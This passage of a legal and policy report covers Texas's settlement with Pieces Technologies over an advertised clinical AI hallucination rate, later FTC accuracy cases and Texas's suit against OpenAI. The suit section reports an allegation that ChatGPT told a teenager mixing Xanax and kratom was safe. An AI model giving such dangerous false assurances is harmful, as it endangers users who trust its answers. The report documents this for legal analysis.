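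A 290-bed hospital in Japan used the same two classes for hallucinations in AI-assisted rehabilitation discharge summaries. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. Five of the six outright fabrications were major.

In each study, roughly half of the hallucinations were major. If Pieces' severe class had been equally broad and SafeRead had removed all kinds of errors equally well, a severe rate of 1 in 100,000 would imply only about 2 hallucinations of any kind per 100,000 summaries, which would be extraordinarily low. If the advertised rate was right, more likely either the company's severe class was much narrower or SafeRead was far better at removing severe errors than minor ones.

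Some evidence suggests that severe errors are a small share of the total. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 100 emergency visits. Both models invented information and omitted relevant details, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. However, a low average can still include a few dangerous errors, and 100 visits are far too few to find errors that occur once in 100,000.

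A pilot at Stanford more closely matched the conditions in which Pieces' product was used. Stanford University (2026) reported that its researchers had built MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts discharge summaries, and deployed it on a 24-bed hospital unit. According to epocrates, the tool drafted each summary, refined it, checked it for hallucinations and linked every statement to its source note. It then emailed the drafts overnight to the unit's 11 attending physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. After ten weeks, the researchers concluded that such tools may be suitable for active clinical care "with minimal safety risk".

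Even if every bed had been full and every patient had received a new draft every night, the pilot would have produced only 1,680 drafts. If none of them had contained a severe error, the upper bound on the severe error rate would have been about 1 in 560. That might be enough for a hospital deciding whether to keep using a tool that its physicians check, but it could not confirm a claim like the one Pieces made. The tool also ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote discharge summaries, which cover a whole hospital stay, while Pieces' working summary changed during the stay.

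One product's error rate is a poor guide to another's. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* compared several systems that write up consultations and found errors in the output of all of them, though the number varied considerably. Determining the error rate of Pieces' product would require examining its summaries.

### The company's white paper

Pieces described its method in an October 2024 white paper, *A System to Classify, Detect, and Prevent Hallucinatory Error in Clinical Summarization*. Amarasingham discussed the paper on the *NerdMDs* podcast the following month. According to Carewe and Gold's episode notes, he explained how the company had developed its scale and stressed inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different reviewers grade the same error. He also said that SafeRead had evolved to address less severe hallucinations, which is consistent with an earlier focus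 on severe ones. The notes do not list the severity classes, the number of summaries Pieces tested or the error rate it found.

The company has good reason to measure inter-rater reliability, because regrading a few errors can change the rate substantially. High agreement would show that its reviewers applied the scale consistently, but not that a hospital would classify the same errors as "severe" or that the reviewers had seen the errors SafeRead missed.

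Under the substantiation rule, the data behind a paper from October 2024 could support the 2023 advertising only if Pieces had already collected them by the time it ran the ads. The company says it spent several years building the scale, so it may have had the data by then, but it could have built the scale long before using it to check enough summaries.

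## Claims about AI accuracy after the settlement, to December 2026

### The settlement's value as a precedent

No later court has to follow the Pieces settlement. The Dallas County court approved the Assurance without ruling on the state's theory, and the terms bind only Pieces. Other states can use the settlement as a model. It showed that a company would accept restrictions under a general consumer law because of a number it had advertised for its AI, and officials can copy its wording, such as the duty to explain a metric or have an independent auditor support it.

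Some law firms expected other states to draw on the settlement. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* called it "likely the first of many enforcement actions" and suggested that its customer disclosures might preview future AI legislation. Kelley Drye thought the terms hinted at what state enforcers believe their consumer laws require of any generative AI company. The firm also recommended that businesses turn the terms into questions to ask when choosing an AI vendor.

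Lawyers who defend companies against attorneys general were more guarded in Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Good Bot* (2025), a podcast episode recorded 12 days after the court approved the Assurance. Chris Carlson stressed that Pieces had admitted nothing and said he took its public rebuttal "very seriously". He also said that he winces at press releases that call something the first of its kind. His colleague Michael Yaghi still thought the settlement showed other states how to use their broad powers well, though he added that the firm would contest such claims. When deciding whether to open an investigation, officials may care more about what terms a company is likely to accept than about how a court would rule.

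The legal idea was older than the settlement. In April 2024, four months before Pieces signed, the Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory warning that companies could break the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting an AI system's reliability or falsely advertising its quality, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Carlson recalled a Massachusetts lawyer telling a conference of attorneys general that anyone waiting for the state's AI regulations was too late, because the consumer protection law already served that purpose.

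### Accuracy cases at the Federal Trade Commission

WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) pointed out that AI companies now faced scrutiny from state attorneys general as well as the FTC. The FTC brought the next two accuracy cases.

In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a San Jose company that makes facial recognition software for home security systems. IntelliVision had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the first two claims and that the third was false because the training images showed only about 100,000 people. The company had used software to create variants of those images. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric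 accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, undermined the company's claims.

IntelliVision settled, and in January 2025 the FTC made final an order forbidding the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy. The proposed order also barred claims about accuracy or bias unless IntelliVision had competent and reliable testing to support them. The government's tests gave the FTC an outside measure of the company's software, but Texas had no similar measure for AI summaries of hospital stays.

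The case against Workado, announced in April 2025, is closer to the Pieces case because it concerned a single accuracy figure. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic text, though the company claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries too.

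The detector's advertised accuracy was much easier to refute than the rate Pieces advertised. In a test of 20 texts whose authorship is known, a detector that is 98% accurate will rarely get more than two wrong, while one that is 53% accurate will get about nine wrong. Confirming Pieces' rate would require hundreds of thousands of summaries and access to confidential patient records. The FTC could therefore publish a competing figure for the detector, which Texas never did for Pieces.

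Under the final order, Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC also required it to keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file four annual compliance reports. The order doesn't require Workado to publish its method. A buyer might therefore learn less from a Workado advertisement than from one that Pieces wrote under the disclosure option in paragraph 17, but an investigator could inspect the evidence Workado has to keep.

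The two FTC cases closely resemble the Texas settlement, but there is no documented link between them and it. Neither FTC announcement mentions Pieces or Texas, and the IntelliVision announcement names the agency's own case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as the forerunner. Both announced cases rest on the federal substantiation rule, which is much older than the Texas settlement.

### Changes in federal policy, and the Texas AI law

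The FTC became more reluctant to police some AI products in 2025. On 22 December it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could draft customer reviews. According to Alston & Bird, the agency decided that its complaint lacked a sufficient legal basis and that the order needlessly held back AI innovation. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, described this as the first FTC action under a White House plan that told the agency to review its orders.

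The Rytr reversal is weak evidence of how the FTC treats claims about accuracy, because the Rytr complaint was about what customers could do with the tool. The FTC accused Workado of misstating what its own product could do, and it brought that case under the same administration that later dropped the Rytr case.

In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal covers companies that secretly steer a system's answers towards ideological or other objectives that users wouldn't expect, and is not mainly about error rates. According to Inside Privacy, earlier FTC initiatives had largely concerned deceptive claims about what AI could do.

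The proposal also bears on state law. Arnold & Porter (2026) traced it to Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump told the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The order gave Colorado's AI law as an example. When Texas applied the DTPA to Pieces, by contrast, the company had to explain a number in its advertising but did not have to change its summaries. A state that uses its consumer law in this way should be fairly safe from the theory in the executive order. Tech Policy Press went further, arguing that the proposed statement makes no meaningful case for overriding state AI laws.

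Federal policy could still affect Texas indirectly, since Texas courts look to FTC practice when they interpret the DTPA's general ban. They would find few firm rulings on AI. *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, observed that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. The federal cases may show what regulators expect, but they leave the law almost as untested as the Pieces settlement did.

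Texas has also had its own AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), since 1 January 2026. The chapter containing its main rules, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, covers anyone who develops an AI system offered or sold in the state. It prohibits conduct such as intentionally building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, but it sets no standard for advertised accuracy. An honest mistake about an error rate would not violate these prohibitions, though it could still violate the DTPA.

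TRAIGA lets the attorney general demand a system's known limitations and the metrics a company uses to evaluate it when investigating a complaint under the Act. That information would be useful in a dispute like the one with Pieces. But the state could already demand documents under the DTPA, so the new law adds little to its power over accuracy claims.

### Texas's later suits under the same statute

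Texas later used the DTPA against much larger technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) includes the Pieces settlement in its history of this campaign. The other cases it describes, against companies such as Meta, Netflix and Discord, concern privacy or children's safety, and none depends on a measured AI error rate.

The suit most relevant to hospital software had little to do with AI accuracy. On 10 December 2025 Texas sued Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, mainly for alleged anticompetitive conduct. The state added a DTPA claim about Epic's advertising to hospitals and other healthcare providers. Bracewell and Syed (2026) noted in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the petition never mentions "consumers". If Epic contests that claim to judgment, a court may have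 to decide whether the statute protects hospitals as buyers, which the Pieces settlement left undecided.

Bracewell and Syed, whose firm has represented Google against Texas, also listed defences that have worked. Google persuaded an appeals court in January 2025 that Texas lacked jurisdiction over it, partly because its employees had directed the disputed statements from outside the state. TikTok had its cases moved to a different county, and has also argued that users of a free platform are not "consumers" under the DTPA. An appeals court refused to intervene on that point in January 2026, and the Texas Supreme Court had not decided it when Bracewell and Syed wrote. Pieces could not have made much use of these arguments because it was a Dallas-area company that sold its software to Texas hospitals. OpenAI is better placed to try them because it is based in California and offers a free version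 of ChatGPT.

### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County on 23 October 2026. The petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a Texas law about children's use of digital services, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), which quotes it at length. Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and that the product encourages self-harm while "falsely representing its safety".

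The allegation closest to the Pieces case is that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Texas could support this allegation with evidence of hallucinations, since they make a product unreliable. But reliability is much broader than a severe hallucination rate, the measure for which Pieces had supplied its own threshold. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had led the public to expect, and then how often ChatGPT could fail before OpenAI's statements became misleading.

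Texas relies partly on incidents already at issue in other lawsuits. In one, a Texas teenager died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. If Texas can prove this account, it will have a named victim and a specific false answer, neither of which it produced against Pieces. One such answer could be strong evidence against a promise that the product is safe, but it would not show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice.

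The state is asking for penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation and for the court to strip the defendants of assets. It says it seeks more than $1 million, which would take 101 violations at the maximum penalty. The total could be far larger, depending on how the court counts violations. Crowell & Moring reported that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under that state's consumer law, at $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

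Texas also wants the court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans, whatever OpenAI's advertising says, until an independent evaluator has approved it. News reports described this evaluator as court-appointed, while the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes says "approved by the Court". Either way, the evaluator would have far more power than the auditor in the Pieces agreement, whom Pieces does not have to hire.

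*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. An OpenAI spokesperson told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards, and that it is committed to working with Texas and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry - not just one company". This first reply did not address the individual allegations, whereas Pieces had responded to Texas by defending the accuracy of its number.

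Paxton filed the suit less than two weeks before an election in which he was the Republican candidate for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported that Elon Musk was "fueling" Paxton's campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. Klibanoff added that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's role in making pornographic deepfakes, although California's attorney general had opened an investigation. This gives OpenAI grounds to question Paxton's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

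Nine other states sued OpenAI before Texas did, so Musk's support for Paxton cannot fully explain the Texas suit. Florida sued first, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of 1 June accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued on 14 October.

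The Texas petition repeats language from Florida's almost word for word. Gizmodo quoted Florida's charge that OpenAI owed its rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)", and the Texas version puts "Texans" in the brackets. The connection to the Pieces case is looser. Both Texas actions came from the same office, relied on the same statute and objected to what a company said about its AI.

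### Pieces after the settlement

Pieces kept growing after the settlement. It had produced 5.4 million summaries by September 2024 and more than 10 million AI-generated documents a year later, although the second count may include other kinds of document. On 30 September 2025 Smarter Technologies, whose software helps hospitals manage billing, announced that it had bought Pieces. It planned to combine Pieces' technology with its own in a product called SmarterNotes.

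The announcement gave no hallucination rate and did not mention the Assurance, but it contained a promise that SmarterNotes would ensure "every note is accurate". Taken literally, this is a bolder claim than the one that drew the state's attention to Pieces, because it rules out even one error in 100,000. Smarter could defend it as puffing. Paragraph 17 of the Assurance probably would not cover the claim, since it contains no metric. Paragraph 18, which forbids unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, would be harder to avoid if the Assurance applies to SmarterNotes.

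Whether the settlement's obligations still apply may depend on how Smarter bought Pieces. If Smarter bought the shares, Pieces would normally remain a legal entity and keep its obligations. If Smarter bought only the assets, it would ordinarily take on only the obligations it had agreed to, with some exceptions for a buyer that merely continues the old business. The announcement doesn't specify which it was. According to McDermott Will & Emery's summary of the Assurance, Pieces must notify its successors about the settlement. Smarter therefore probably knew the terms, but being notified does not by itself bind it to them.

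Pieces was still bound by the Assurance when Smarter announced the purchase, two days before the first anniversary of the court's approval, when the company could first ask the state to rescind it. McDermott Will & Emery listed the grounds for such a request as the company's compliance, changes in regulation, and developments in generative AI or in the industry's standards for measuring it. Pieces had defended its own severity scale by saying that no industry-wide scale existed, so if one emerged, the company could offer to adopt it in exchange for release from the state's terms.

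The Assurance runs until October 2029 unless the state agrees to end it early. Paxton's term as attorney general ends in January 2027, so his successor will be responsible for enforcing it for more than half of its five years and will decide any request to rescind it in that time.
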